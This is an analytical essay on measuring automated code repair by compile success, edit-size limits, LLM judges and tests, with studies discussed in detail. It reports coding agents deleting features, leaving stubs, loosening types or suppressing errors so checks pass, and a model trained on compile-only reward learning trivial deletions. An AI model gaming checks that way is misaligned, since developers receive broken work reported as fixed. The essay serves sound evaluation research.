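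In another case the difference is smaller. A library defined a trait with a function called `mend`, and the compiler reported an error because the size of the values `mend` would handle was not known. It suggested restricting that one function to types of known size, and the developer did so. RustAssistant restricted the whole trait, which excludes types of unknown size from all of it rather than only from `mend`. The difference matters in practice only if such a type needs the trait.

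An evaluator who required a match with the developer's version would reject both fixes, and one who looked only at runtime behaviour would accept both. Neither rule fits well, because matching would also reject fix E to `balance`, which merges two arms and is just as good as the developer's version, while checking only runtime behaviour would accept the loss of `const`. The two stricter percentages, 52.7% and 68.7%, are best read as measuring different things.

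The researchers write that the fixes in this category do not alter the program's runtime behaviour, which is odd because they also hold that a program that fails type checking has no well-defined behaviour. The description makes sense if they compared each fix with the developer's version. It also makes sense for `const` if one ignores the `const` rule, which, like the ownership rules, mainly forbids things. But this second reading would not work where the broken program is missing a piece.

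This happened in some of the 9 commits whose behaviour changed. In a few, the fix was plainly wrong because RustAssistant had deleted code or rewritten unrelated functions. Others involved the same error as `balance`, a `match` with no arm for one of the possible values. The model supplied the right arm when the `match` merely converted each value to its name. In such cases the existing arms show what is needed, since a programmer who has written `Status::Paid => "Paid"` almost certainly wants `Status::Refunded => "Refunded"`. When the `match` did something more complex, the model's arm differed from the developer's. The researchers reasonably call such mismatches understandable. In `balance`, for example, the existing arms don't show how to handle refunds.

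### How far to trust the judgements

The researchers wrote all the tests for the two smaller datasets, which they acknowledge as a possible weakness. To guard against bias, they designed the tests independently of the tool's implementation. This makes the tests less likely to favour RustAssistant, but it doesn't show that they are strict enough. The 14 and 7 failures include only the wrong fixes that the tests detected. A single test can fully check `get_value`, because the function takes no input, but it can't fully check one that takes input.

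For the real commits, several people judged the fixes and reached a consensus. That is better than one person's opinion, but the RustAssistant researchers were grading their own tool, and the preprint does not report how often the judges agreed before discussion. In Karimipour and colleagues' study of null errors in Java programs that already ran, the reviewers at first agreed only slightly more often than chance. Judging whether a semicolon is right is surely easier than those reviewers' task, but predicting from the text alone whether a fix changes a large library's behaviour may not be.

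Every commit in the audit compiled, so the researchers could have checked some of these estimates by running the libraries' own tests, where those existed. This would also have shown how often tests and human judgement agree, because the study used tests on small programs and human judgement on real ones, but never both on the same fix. In the talk, Deligiannis mentions unit tests as a further check once the code builds.

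For the matching category, the researchers compared each repaired passage with the latest code on the library's main branch, not with the developers' original fix. Developers may have rewritten the passage since fixing the error, so a fix identical to their original one could count as not matching, which would make the 52.7% too low. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their C and C++ collection by tracing each failure to the change that repaired it.

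Another problem could push the figure up. The latest code of a popular library is public, so GPT-4 may have seen it in training. The researchers say that, as far as they know, nobody had published these fixes as fixes or alongside the error messages, but they accept that the training data might have included the repaired code. A model that has memorized the later version of a file can match it without working out what the developer intended. Stack Overflow answers are public too, so GPT-4 could also have recalled the shared pointer in the table example from its training data.

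For the 55 unambiguous commits, more than half of the 96, the researchers relied on the type checker and on there being "mostly a unique way" to fix such errors. That is usually true of a missing semicolon but less reliably true of a missing brace, which they put in the same category. Suppose a program should send a receipt if an order is paid, then archive the order whether or not it was paid, but the closing brace of the "if" block is missing. A model could put the brace after the first step or after the second. Both versions compile, but the second never archives an unpaid order. The indentation will often show which version the developer meant, but the compiler ignores it.

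The researchers also tried RustAssistant on reports from Clippy, Rust's standard linter, which flags poor style and needless complexity. The code came from ten popular libraries and already compiled, so these were not compilation errors. RustAssistant removed 259 of 346 reports, or 75%, while Clippy's own automatic fixes removed 109. Of RustAssistant's results, these were checked the least, although they would have been the easiest to check.

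The only criterion was whether Clippy still reported the problem. Deleting the offending code would often have satisfied it. A style fix should normally leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and here the original program was available to run for comparison. The researchers say they would need to inspect the fixes or rerun existing tests before they could claim the tool was ready for this use.

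## Compiling without errors as the measure

Compile success is the easiest of the substitutes to measure. An evaluator applies the fix, runs the compiler and records whether the program builds. Nobody has to write a test, find the developer's version or read the code, and two evaluators who use the same compiler and settings will get the same result.

### One run, several scores

Evaluators still have to choose what to count. In *DeepFix*, Gupta, Pal and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to repair C programs from an introductory programming course. Of 6,971 student programs that did not compile, it fixed 27% completely and 19% partially, and it removed 32% of the compiler's 16,743 error messages. An evaluator could report the success rate for this one run as 27%, 32% or, by including partial fixes, 46%.

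The figures can differ much more in a large project. *Byam* (2025) tests language models on projects that stopped compiling after an update to a library they use. In one project, the model removed 86 of 91 errors but completely repaired only 2 of the 15 faulty files, and the build still failed. Across all the builds that still failed, the best combination of model and prompt removed 741 of 955 errors. The error count is worth reporting because a developer would probably rather start from 5 errors than from 91, but it is a poor guide to how many projects now build.

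Error counts also depend on how the compiler reports errors. One missing brace can cause several messages, and a syntax error can hide type errors because many compilers stop before they check any types. Suppose a program has a missing bracket and two type errors. The compiler may at first report only the missing bracket, in which case correctly fixing it raises the count from one to two.

This matters for a third variant of the measure, which accepts an edit if it causes no new errors. DeepFix used this variant while repairing a program, keeping an edit if the compiler produced no more messages than before. It would therefore have rejected the correct repair of that bracket, and it could have kept an edit that changed the code without repairing anything.

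Even the strictest variant, the share of programs that build, depends on which errors a collection contains. *PhantomRun* (Fu, Ermedahl and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models on 4,248 compilation errors from open-source projects for embedded systems, which run inside devices. The best model fixed 52% of the syntax errors but only 32% of the errors involving a particular circuit board or chip, which made up 61% of the collection. The same model would have scored higher on a collection with a larger share of syntax errors.

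### Errors that the compiler nearly settles

A successful build shows that the program breaks none of the rules the compiler checks. This is a demanding test in a large project, because an edit in one file can break code in many others. A successful build is stronger evidence that a fix is right when fewer different repairs would compile.

A missing semicolon usually has only one sensible repair, as does a missing colon after a Python `if`. In *Break-It-Fix-It*, Yasunaga and Liang (2021) trained a model to repair Python syntax errors, and it succeeded on 98% of missing colons. They counted a repair as successful if the edit was small and Python's parser, which checks grammar, accepted the result. They did not check what the repaired code did, but the parser will rarely accept a small edit that adds a colon in the wrong place.

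The parser is much less informative about indentation, which Python uses to show which lines belong together. Yasunaga and Liang's model succeeded on 86% of indentation errors, which were the largest group in their test set, with 6,307 of 15,055 examples. Here is the earlier example of receipts and archiving, rewritten in Python with the indentation missing:

```python
if order.paid:
send_receipt(order)
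archive(order)
```

As with the missing brace, a model could put the last line inside the `if` block or outside it. The parser accepts both versions, so both would count as successes.

Undeclared names leave at least as much room for mistaken fixes. If a C program adds up prices in a variable called `total` and then prints `totl`, a model could correct the spelling or declare a new variable called `totl`. Both versions can compile, but the second prints a variable that never received the sum. Undeclared names are common in professional code too, including the code collected by Li and colleagues, who also compare fixes with the developers' own.

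With capable models and short programs, counting the repairs that compile may only slightly overstate the number of good ones. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, gave nine models 50 syntax errors and 50 type errors from students' OCaml programs and asked for each repair five times. They gave the top grade to clean repairs and the second grade to code that compiled but contained needless changes, such as extra helper functions. For the three best models, only about 2% to 8% of the answers received the second grade. However, the rubric had no separate grade for code that compiled but computed the wrong thing, so these figures mostly show how often the models made needless changes.

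### Ways to compile without a repair

A model can also make a program compile by removing the code that caused the error, as fix D does when it deletes the Refunded status. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often current coding agents do something similar. Most of the faults in that study were violations of a project's own rules, such as a ban on console output in certain code, rather than compilation errors. But the fixes were judged in the same way, by whether the check that reported the fault stopped reporting it.

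Wynter planted faults in 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a project), each of which added a small feature. Three Claude models reviewed each pull request five times, with instructions to fix any problems it introduced. A run counted as a repair only if the fault was gone and every new file still contained code.

| Model working alone | Fault gone | Fault repaired | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
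| Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 28% | 10% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 72% | 47% | 25% |
| Fable 5.1 | 80% | 45% | 35% |

The largest model, Fable, ranks first if a fix only has to remove the fault, but slightly behind Sonnet if the fix also has to keep the feature. The fault was usually in a file the pull request had added, so deleting the file removed both the fault and the developer's new work.

In another part of the study, the agents received reports from a commercial checker that also warned them when they had deleted a new file. With these reports, the small, medium and large models removed the feature in 7, 2 and 0 of 125 runs. With only the deletion warning turned off, the numbers rose to 19, 29 and 17. Wynter's company sells the checker, which is a reason for caution about the size of the benefit, though the study's scorer did not use it.

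The warning covered only whole files. Wynter later examined 851 runs that the scorer had counted as repairs, including some from a comparison with another tool. In 21 of them the agent had kept the file but deleted the behaviour it was meant to add, and in 4 it had left a stub, a placeholder with no working code. Fix C is also a stub, so it would compile and a search for deleted files would miss it. Wynter recommends that evaluators report deletion as a separate outcome. This would be just as useful for compilation errors, and finding deleted files takes almost no effort.

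A model can also leave the faulty code in place and turn off the check. In TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, the comment `@ts-expect-error` makes the compiler ignore an error on the next line. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old projects and insert this comment when they cannot remove an error without changing what the program does. If the error looks like a real bug, the comment marks it for a person to review. After each edit, the software also translates the code into plain JavaScript and compares it with the earlier translation to catch changes in behaviour.

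Marking suppressed errors with comments is a responsible way to use suppression, because the developer can find every error the agents left behind. But an evaluator who checks only whether the program compiles will score a marked bug the same as a fixed one. Counting the suppression comments before and after the agents' changes would distinguish the two.

Loosening a type is harder to notice. A TypeScript programmer can give a value the type `any`, and the compiler then stops checking most of what the program does with it. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared 545 type-related pull requests by coding agents with 269 by people. On average, the agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request and the people 0.24 times. The agents also used assertions more, which make the compiler accept without checking that a value has a certain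 type or is not missing.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put compiling ahead of sound types. Their data fit that explanation but do not establish it. They counted how often `any` appeared, which does not show how often an agent used it to get rid of an error. Their averages are also per pull request, so they would be higher for agents that wrote more code. The agents also differed, and GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added the type.

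The researchers were surprised that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of those written by people. But projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and only 2.6% of the human ones, which suggests that most of the human ones were still waiting for a decision. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the human ones. The figures are therefore poor evidence that reviewers overlook loose types.

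The wildcard arm in fix B to `balance` has the same drawback as `any`, since it hides later mistakes from the compiler too.

### Limits on the size of an edit

Researchers have tried to block such shortcuts since the early neural repair tools. Gupta and colleagues noted that a careless fix might delete the faulty line, so DeepFix rejected any edit that dropped names or keywords from the original line. In the `balance` example, this rule would reject fix D and accept the other four. The rule, taken literally, would also reject a fix that corrects a misspelled name.

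Gupta and colleagues had no correct versions of the students' programs, so they could not check how many of the accepted fixes were right. They did have correct versions of a second set of 9,230 programs, because they had planted the errors themselves. In that set, 65% of the network's first fixes matched the expected one exactly. But the planted errors were evidently easier, since the network made 56% of those programs compile, compared with 27% of the real ones. The 65% figure therefore can't be applied to the students' own mistakes.

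Yasunaga and Liang added a limit on the size of the edit. They counted a Python repair as successful only if the parser accepted it and it was fewer than five tokens away from the broken code. A token is the smallest unit of a program's text, such as a name, number or bracket, and the distance is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace. They explain in a footnote that they wanted repairs to preserve the program's meaning, but used edit distance because preserving meaning is hard to ensure automatically.

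Their headline results use two different standards. The 90.5% success rate on Python code counts only fixes within the limit, while the 71.7% on DeepFix's C programs counts any fix that compiles.

The limit protects against fixes that delete or rewrite large parts of a program. It suits the errors they chose it for, because fixing a missing bracket or colon takes only one token. It does not help with the indentation example above, because their method marks the start and end of an indented block with one token each, so the right and wrong repairs each insert two tokens.

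It works even less well for `balance`. This may be a little unfair, since nobody designed the limit for missing arms in Rust, but the problem is a general one. The table counts `::` and `=>` as one token each:

| Fix | Tokens changed | Fewer than five? | What the developer meant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: delete the Refunded status | 2 | Yes | No |
| B: wildcard arm that charges the full price | 4 | Yes | No |
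| E: merge Paid and Refunded into one arm | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| A: the developer's own arm | 6 | No | Yes |
| C: arm with `todo!()` | 9 | No | No |

The limit accepts two wrong fixes, B and D, and rejects the developer's own, A. Raising it to seven would let A pass, but any limit that accepts A also accepts B and D, because they are smaller edits. When a developer has started adding something new, finishing it often takes a larger edit than removing it.

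The size of an edit also depends on how a tool presents the problem to the model. In *Repairing Bugs in Python Assignments Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Cambronero and colleagues (2022) found that a model tended to make unnecessary changes when given a student's whole program. When they gave it only the block around a syntax error, the average edit fell from 9.38 to 5.46 tokens, which is still above Yasunaga and Liang's limit.

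Evaluators also need to decide how to count deletions. Fu and colleagues measured fixes in changed lines but counted a whole-file deletion as zero, because some of the models' fixes deleted a lot of code just to get the build to pass. This keeps a few huge deletions from distorting the average, but it also records the most destructive fixes as the smallest, so they can't be identified from the size statistics.

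### Training a model to compile

Training a model to make programs compile can turn a shortcut that is rare in ordinary use into the model's usual answer. *CCrepairBench* contains the clearest experiment on this. It started from Microsoft's list of C++ compiler errors and used a language model to write short programs that trigger each one. It then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by reinforcement learning. The model proposed several repairs for each program, received a numerical reward for each, and became more likely to produce the kinds of repair that earned more.

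A second, much larger language model acts as the judge. It sees the broken program, the error message and the proposed repair, and chooses one of four labels:

- A *genuine fix* resolves the error and keeps the original logic and functions.
- A *trivial deletion* makes the code compile by removing the offending part.
- An *excessive modification* changes more than the error requires.
- An *invalid fix* fails to correct the error or introduces a new one.

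The reward is the sum of two parts:

*R* = *S*<sub>judge</sub> + *S*<sub>compile</sub>

The first part of the score is 0.5 if the judge chooses "genuine fix" and 0 otherwise. The second is 0.5 if the program compiles and the first part is above zero. A genuine fix therefore scores 1 if it compiles and 0.5 if it doesn't, while a deletion scores 0 even if the program compiles.

The researchers then varied the value of the judge's part. They also trained a version of the model to imitate a larger model's correct repairs.

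| Training | Compile success | Genuine fixes, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Imitation of a larger model | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Full system, judge's part worth 0.5 | 81.9% | 70.8% |
| Judge's part worth 0.9 | 81.1% | 69.4% |
| Judge's part worth 0.1 | 33.5% | 27.6% |
| Judge's part worth 0 | 97.0% | 0.9% |

Without any reward for a genuine fix, the model reached 97.0% compile success but almost never repaired anything. Trivial deletions accounted for 96% of its successful compilations. Although it had only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), by compile success alone it would have beaten every other model in the paper, including several with more than 70 billion.

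With the judge's part at zero, the formula as printed would never give the compile bonus, so the researchers must have removed that condition for the last row. They also don't explain why a value of 0.1 left the model worse than no training, so the row with 0.1 shouldn't be read as a point on a smooth trade-off between compiling and repairing.

Compile success worked much better for comparing models that had not been trained on it alone. The paper reports compile success and genuine fixes for 16 models, including its own full system. The two measures rank the models in almost the same order, with only three pairs of neighbours swapped. This agrees with the RustAssistant experiments, where compile success was enough to choose the best answer format.

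### How far to trust the judge

The figures for genuine fixes depend on the judge, so the researchers compared its labels with those of five experts. The experts sorted 100 repairs into the four labels, and the most common choice for each repair became the standard answer. Against this standard, the judge had an F1 score of 0.602. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the judge's uses of a label that were correct with the share of repairs deserving that label that the judge found. The experts scored 0.592 when compared with one another in the same way. The researchers put the score for random guessing at 25%.

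They conclude that the judge is reliable because it scored slightly higher than the experts. But the judge's score compares it with the experts' combined answer, while the experts' score compares them with each other one at a time. A combined answer usually has fewer individual mistakes, so an expert would probably also have scored higher against it. Even a judge as good as an expert may not be reliable, because the experts disagreed a great deal about what counts as a genuine fix.

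It is hard to tell how much this affects the 70.8%, because the paper doesn't report how often the judge accepted false fixes or rejected genuine ones. Suppose it accepted 80% of the genuine fixes and 20% of the others. The true share of genuine fixes would then be about 85%. If it accepted 95% and 35%, the true share would be about 60%. These rates are invented, but we can't tell from the overall F1 of 0.602 which pair is closer to the truth.

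The judge also helped train the model it then scored, a problem AkiraRust shares. Some of the rise from 49.9% to 70.8% may come from the model learning to produce fixes that this judge rates highly. Compile success, measured without the judge, also rose from 63.9% to 81.9%, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

The result for deletions is much more reliable. The judge labelled only 0.9% of the repairs from the last row as genuine, so it can hardly have accepted many deletions by mistake. Deletions are also the easiest bad fixes to recognise, because comparing the two versions shows the missing code.

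Fix B would be a harder test. It deletes nothing, changes one line and removes the compiler error, so none of the three labels for bad fixes clearly describes it.

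## Passing tests as the measure

One short test is enough to catch fix B. It calls `balance` with a refunded order priced at 50 and checks that the result is 0, but fix B returns 50. Fix C fails the same test by stopping the program. With fix D, the test doesn't compile because it names a status that no longer exists. Fixes A and E pass.

A test suite, a project's collection of such tests, can therefore substitute for a specification, but only for the cases someone thought to include. If the test had used a price of 0, fix B would have passed, because the full price of a free order is also 0.

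A plausible fix is correct only if the repaired program does what its developer meant on every input it should handle. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, audited 33 studies of how researchers judge fixes. They argue that whether a plausible fix can be taken as correct depends on which behaviour the tests exercise, whether the expected results are right, and whether the tests ran properly.

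### The two-part rule

Studies of fixes to running programs often use a rule with two parts. It is best known from SWE-bench, a benchmark that takes its problems from reports in open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with the developer fix and the tests that the developers added alongside it. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the benchmark sorts the tests by how they behave before and after the developer fix:

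- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the fix and pass after it. They check whether a new fix solves the problem.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both times. They check whether a new fix has broken anything else.

A model's fix counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both groups. The model sees neither group.

If the old version doesn't compile, running the tests before the fix gives almost no information. Every test fails, so none can be PASS_TO_PASS, and every test that passes with the developer's fix becomes FAIL_TO_PASS. In the shop's program, a test of how addresses are printed would count as evidence that the fix handles refunds.

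Whether or not the original program compiled, a fix must pass every test that passes with the developer fix. But if the program didn't compile, the evaluator can't be sure that any of those tests is sensitive to the fault. Even a test that checks nothing would count as FAIL_TO_PASS, whereas in a program that ran, a FAIL_TO_PASS test has at least detected something wrong with the old behaviour. If no developer fix exists yet, the evaluator has no second run to compare with the first and can't sort the tests into groups from the broken version alone.

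Xiang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents*, faced this problem when they built a similar benchmark for Rust. They first added the developers' new tests to the old code and ran the suite. The test code doesn't compile if a new test calls a function that only the fix supplies. The researchers counted compilation errors as test failures, which is reasonable because there is no other result to record. But such a failure shows only that a name was missing, not that the test can detect wrong behaviour. They also checked their candidates by hand, partly to make sure the change from failing to passing wasn't trivial, and kept 500 of 1,040.

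An evaluator can partly restore the PASS_TO_PASS group by running the tests on the last version that compiled. This works only for behaviour that should stay the same. If the shop had a test that counted the statuses and expected two, that test would pass on the old version and fail after the right fix. The difficulty also arises with programs that run. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) note that repair systems can access a project's old tests but don't know which of them should still pass after the repair.

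### What the old tests make of "balance"

Suppose the shop wrote these tests before it added the Refunded status:

```rust
assert_eq!(balance(Status::Unpaid, 50), 50);
assert_eq!(balance(Status::Paid, 50), 0);
```

All five fixes pass, even though the test suite runs every line of the function as it was before the change and checks the result each time.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest treating low coverage as an early sign of trouble, where coverage is the share of code that the tests run. They found that the tests usually ran all the changed lines of correct fixes, while the median for overfitting fixes was below 80%. In `balance`, this sign would mislead. The old tests never run the new arm in fixes A, B and C, so all three would look suspicious, including the developer's own. Fix D adds no code that could go unrun, so it would look safe.

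Someone therefore has to write a test for refunds and know what a refunded customer owes, just as RustAssistant's researchers knew what their own small programs should do.

### A pipeline that only builds

Many projects have a continuous integration (CI) pipeline that runs automatically whenever someone proposes a change, typically building, testing and analysing the code. A fix that passes the project's own pipeline has met the standard that the developers set for themselves.

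In their study of embedded systems, Fu and colleagues report a "CI pass rate" of up to 45%. The model CodeLlama reached this rate on errors from Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, when the prompt included an example of a human fix from the same project. Despite its name, the rate is another measure of compile success and doesn't show whether the fixes passed Zephyr's tests, because Fu and colleagues reran only the build stage.

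Fu and colleagues examined 10,014 failed change requests in these projects, and only 1,000 of them failed at the build stage. A change that gets through the build after a fix may well fail at a later stage.

One of their examples shows what a test would have to catch. A program switches on a light called `LED_BLUE`, but the code for the chosen circuit board defines no such name, and the compiler suggests `LED_RED` instead. The model's fix follows the suggestion:

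```diff
- DigitalOut led(LED_BLUE);
+ DigitalOut led(LED_RED);
```

The program builds again, and the fix is probably fine if the light only shows that the device is on. But if blue means "connected" and red means "fault" in the manual, the device now reports a fault whenever it connects. A test could detect this only if its author knew what the colours meant and it ran on the board or a simulation of the board. Fu and colleagues plan to run the projects' test suites in future work.

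### Wrong fixes that pass

The best measurements of how many wrong fixes pass tests come from programs that already ran before they were fixed. Tests are better at catching wrong fixes in these programs than wrong fixes for compilation errors, because the test suite normally includes at least one test that has detected the fault.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the fixes reported for three early repair systems, which generated many edits and kept those that passed the tests. They found that the overwhelming majority of the fixes were incorrect. Because the evaluation software contained errors, it had accepted most of the fixes even though they did not produce the right outputs for the tests. In one case, according to Wu and colleagues, the program under repair was the interpreter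 for the PHP language, and the evaluation used the repaired interpreter to help check its own test results.

Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality. It produced at least as many plausible fixes as any of the three earlier systems. Deleting code can therefore make a program pass its tests, just as it can make it compile, provided that no test depends on the deleted code.

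In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues pointed out in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* that researchers had been evaluating such systems with the same tests used to produce the fixes, so they could not tell a correct fix from one that merely fitted those tests. Smith and colleagues instead judged fixes to small student programs with a separate set of tests. According to Wu and colleagues, the study found that better tests during repair led to better fixes, and that novice programmers' own fixes also overfitted.

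Later evaluation software also had errors. SWE-bench determines which tests passed by reading the log that a test run prints. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that the log readers often failed when a test's entry ran over two lines. In one case, the reader recorded "Regression for #9362" as a test name. A corrected reader changed the recorded tests for more than half the problems in the benchmark's Lite and Verified subsets. It also exposed 64 wrong fixes in Lite and 79 in Verified that had counted as passing. The subsets overlap, so these numbers can't be added.

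Compilation errors make such mistakes easier because a program that doesn't build prints no test results. A reader that looks only for reported failures would find none and might record a success.

The same study also found missing tests. In one problem, a function that fits a curve to two columns of data had to handle missing values. The original test removed values from both columns at once. One agent's fix passed that test but stopped with an error when only one column had gaps. In all, Yu and colleagues found 26 problems in Verified whose tests were too weak, and 92 of the 584 fixes that had passed those tests failed the stronger ones.

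### When a model writes the tests

A coding agent usually has no test for the behaviour it is supposed to add, so it often writes one. Ahmed and colleagues measured how reliable such tests are, again on Python programs that ran. For each of 449 problems, one tool wrote a fix and another wrote a test from the problem description, both using the same language model. If the fix failed the test, the model could revise either of them, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the developers' tests, which they had withheld.

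| Model | Stage | Fixes that passed the model's test | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before the loop | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After the loop | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before the loop | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After the loop | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The loop looks more useful if one counts only the fixes that pass the model's own test. For Claude, it produced 22 more of these, but 14 failed the withheld tests. Of the other eight, one was for a problem that already had a good fix. The loop also spoiled good fixes for two other problems, so the net gain was five problems.

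In one of these problems, a website's administration page displayed stored data with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The description gave one example, and the model's test checked only that one. The revised fix converted the data to the right format and showed the placeholder for an empty value if the conversion failed. The developers' test expected data that could not be converted to appear unchanged, but the description doesn't mention such data.

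Ahmed and colleagues also tried showing the models the developers' new tests. Among the fixes that then passed those tests, 13 of Claude's 223 and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 failed older tests that should still have passed. The PASS_TO_PASS group is therefore still needed, even when the tests of the new behaviour are very good.

Both models are old by now. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, tested much newer ones and used a stricter standard. They collected 82,579 fixes that coding agents had written for 619 problems, and labelled each one right or wrong by running the official tests. They then had agents write their own tests for every problem and ran these on all the collected fixes. These are the results for four of the agents:

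| Model | Test detects the problem and accepts the developer fix | Wrong fixes rejected | Right fixes accepted | No mistakes on a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

The figures in the last column are less bad than they look, because the average problem has over 130 collected fixes and misjudging even one is enough to spoil the result. Lu and colleagues had also removed the problems that were easy to write tests for. It is more worrying that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only half of the correct fixes.

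How much we can trust a fix that passes such tests depends on what share of the fixes were right to begin with. Suppose 50 of 100 fixes are right and GPT-5.6 Sol's average rates apply. The tests would accept about 25 right fixes and at most 6 wrong ones. If only 20 of the 100 were right, the tests would accept about 10 right fixes and up to 9 wrong ones, so a fix that passed could be almost as likely to be wrong as right.

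One of the model's tests shows both kinds of mistake. The problem was that Caddy, a web server, failed to start if a setting listed more than one network address. The model's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a fix that the official tests reject. It also required an error message if the setting was empty, so it rejected a fix that the official tests accept. The problem description specifies neither the order nor the error message, so a developer might have agreed with the model on either point.

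With `balance`, a model could easily carry the same misreading into both the fix and the test. If it assumes that a refunded customer still owes the price, it can write fix B and a test that expects 50. The test will pass and look like independent confirmation.

### Right fixes that fail

Tests can also be too strict. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original benchmark's problems and flagged 61.1% of them because the tests might reject valid fixes. The review was cautious, since three people checked each problem and one serious objection was enough to flag it. In one problem, a user reported that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI kept 500 problems that passed the review.

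OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems. The tests were too narrow in 35.5%, enforcing details of one particular solution, and too wide in 18.8%, checking behaviour the description did not ask for.

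OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Bad tests cause failures, so the sample should contain a higher proportion of them than the benchmark as a whole. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which means at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed.

One narrow test in the audit concerned pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The developers had added a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imported it by name. The description did not include that name, so a fix that solved the problem another way failed before any test could run.

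This strictness would be especially damaging in Rust or C++. If one test calls a function that a fix doesn't define, the whole test program may not compile, and then none of its tests can run. The evaluator would see another compilation error and could easily blame the fix.

The example of a wide test comes from sympy, a mathematics library. Its developers fixed three faults in one change, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

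Some models passed unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one problem, the test required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. A pass on an overly strict test may be evidence that the model was trained on the developer's fix.

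OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 problems are broken. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken problems, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

These totals include both tests that wrongly reject fixes and tests that wrongly pass them. For 9.4% of all the problems, the engineers most often chose weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main flaw. The figure from the agents' review was 4.1%. By the time of the audit, the best models were solving 80.3% of Pro. If 30% of it is broken, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken problems, presumably because some tests were too weak or because the models guessed or remembered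 requirements they had not been given.

The audits also affect Lu and colleagues' results, because 342 of their 619 problems come from SWE-Bench Pro and official tests decided which fixes counted as right. Lu and colleagues screened out problems with poor tests, first with a language model and then by hand, but some of the "right" fixes that models' tests rejected may still have been wrong, and some of the "wrong" fixes that those tests accepted may have been right.

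### What adding tests can do

If some tests are too weak, the obvious remedy is to add more. Write *S*(*T*) for the set of proposed fixes that pass every test in a suite *T*. If *T*′ contains all the tests in *T* and some new ones, then

*S*(*T*′) ⊆ *S*(*T*)

because a fix that passes every test in the larger suite has also passed every test in the smaller one. New tests can therefore remove fixes from the accepted set but never add any. Wu and colleagues point out that this holds if the proposed fixes stay the same and the tests give the same result on every run.

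The formula doesn't show whether the removed fixes were wrong. Suppose an evaluator starts with the two old tests of `balance` and adds one of three new ones. The last of these calls `is_settled`, a helper function that we can imagine the developer writing at the same time as fix A:

| Suite | Fixes that pass |
|---|---|
| The two old tests | A, B, C, D, E |
| Old tests, and a refunded order at 50 must owe 0 | A, E |
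| Old tests, and a refunded order at 50 must owe 50 | B |
| Old tests, and `is_settled` must return true for a refunded order | None, unless a fix happens to add that function |

Each addition makes the suite stricter, but only one improves it.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to strengthen the tests for the 500 problems in Verified. The model wrote new tests using the developer fix as a guide. It also produced subtly wrong versions of that fix and wrote more tests to catch those the tests missed. The researchers inspected the results by hand and found that the new tests for 53 problems enforced incidental details of the developer fix. After they corrected those tests, the stronger suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

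Some of those 2,184 fixes may have been right. In one problem, the developers of Django, a web framework, changed how it passes a database password to another program, and their fix converts the password to text first. Another 25 fixes left out the conversion. They passed the original test, which used a text password, but failed a new test that used other kinds of value. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. Their summary of the request does not mention passwords that are not text, so whether the fixes are wrong depends on whether anyone would configure Django with a number as the password.

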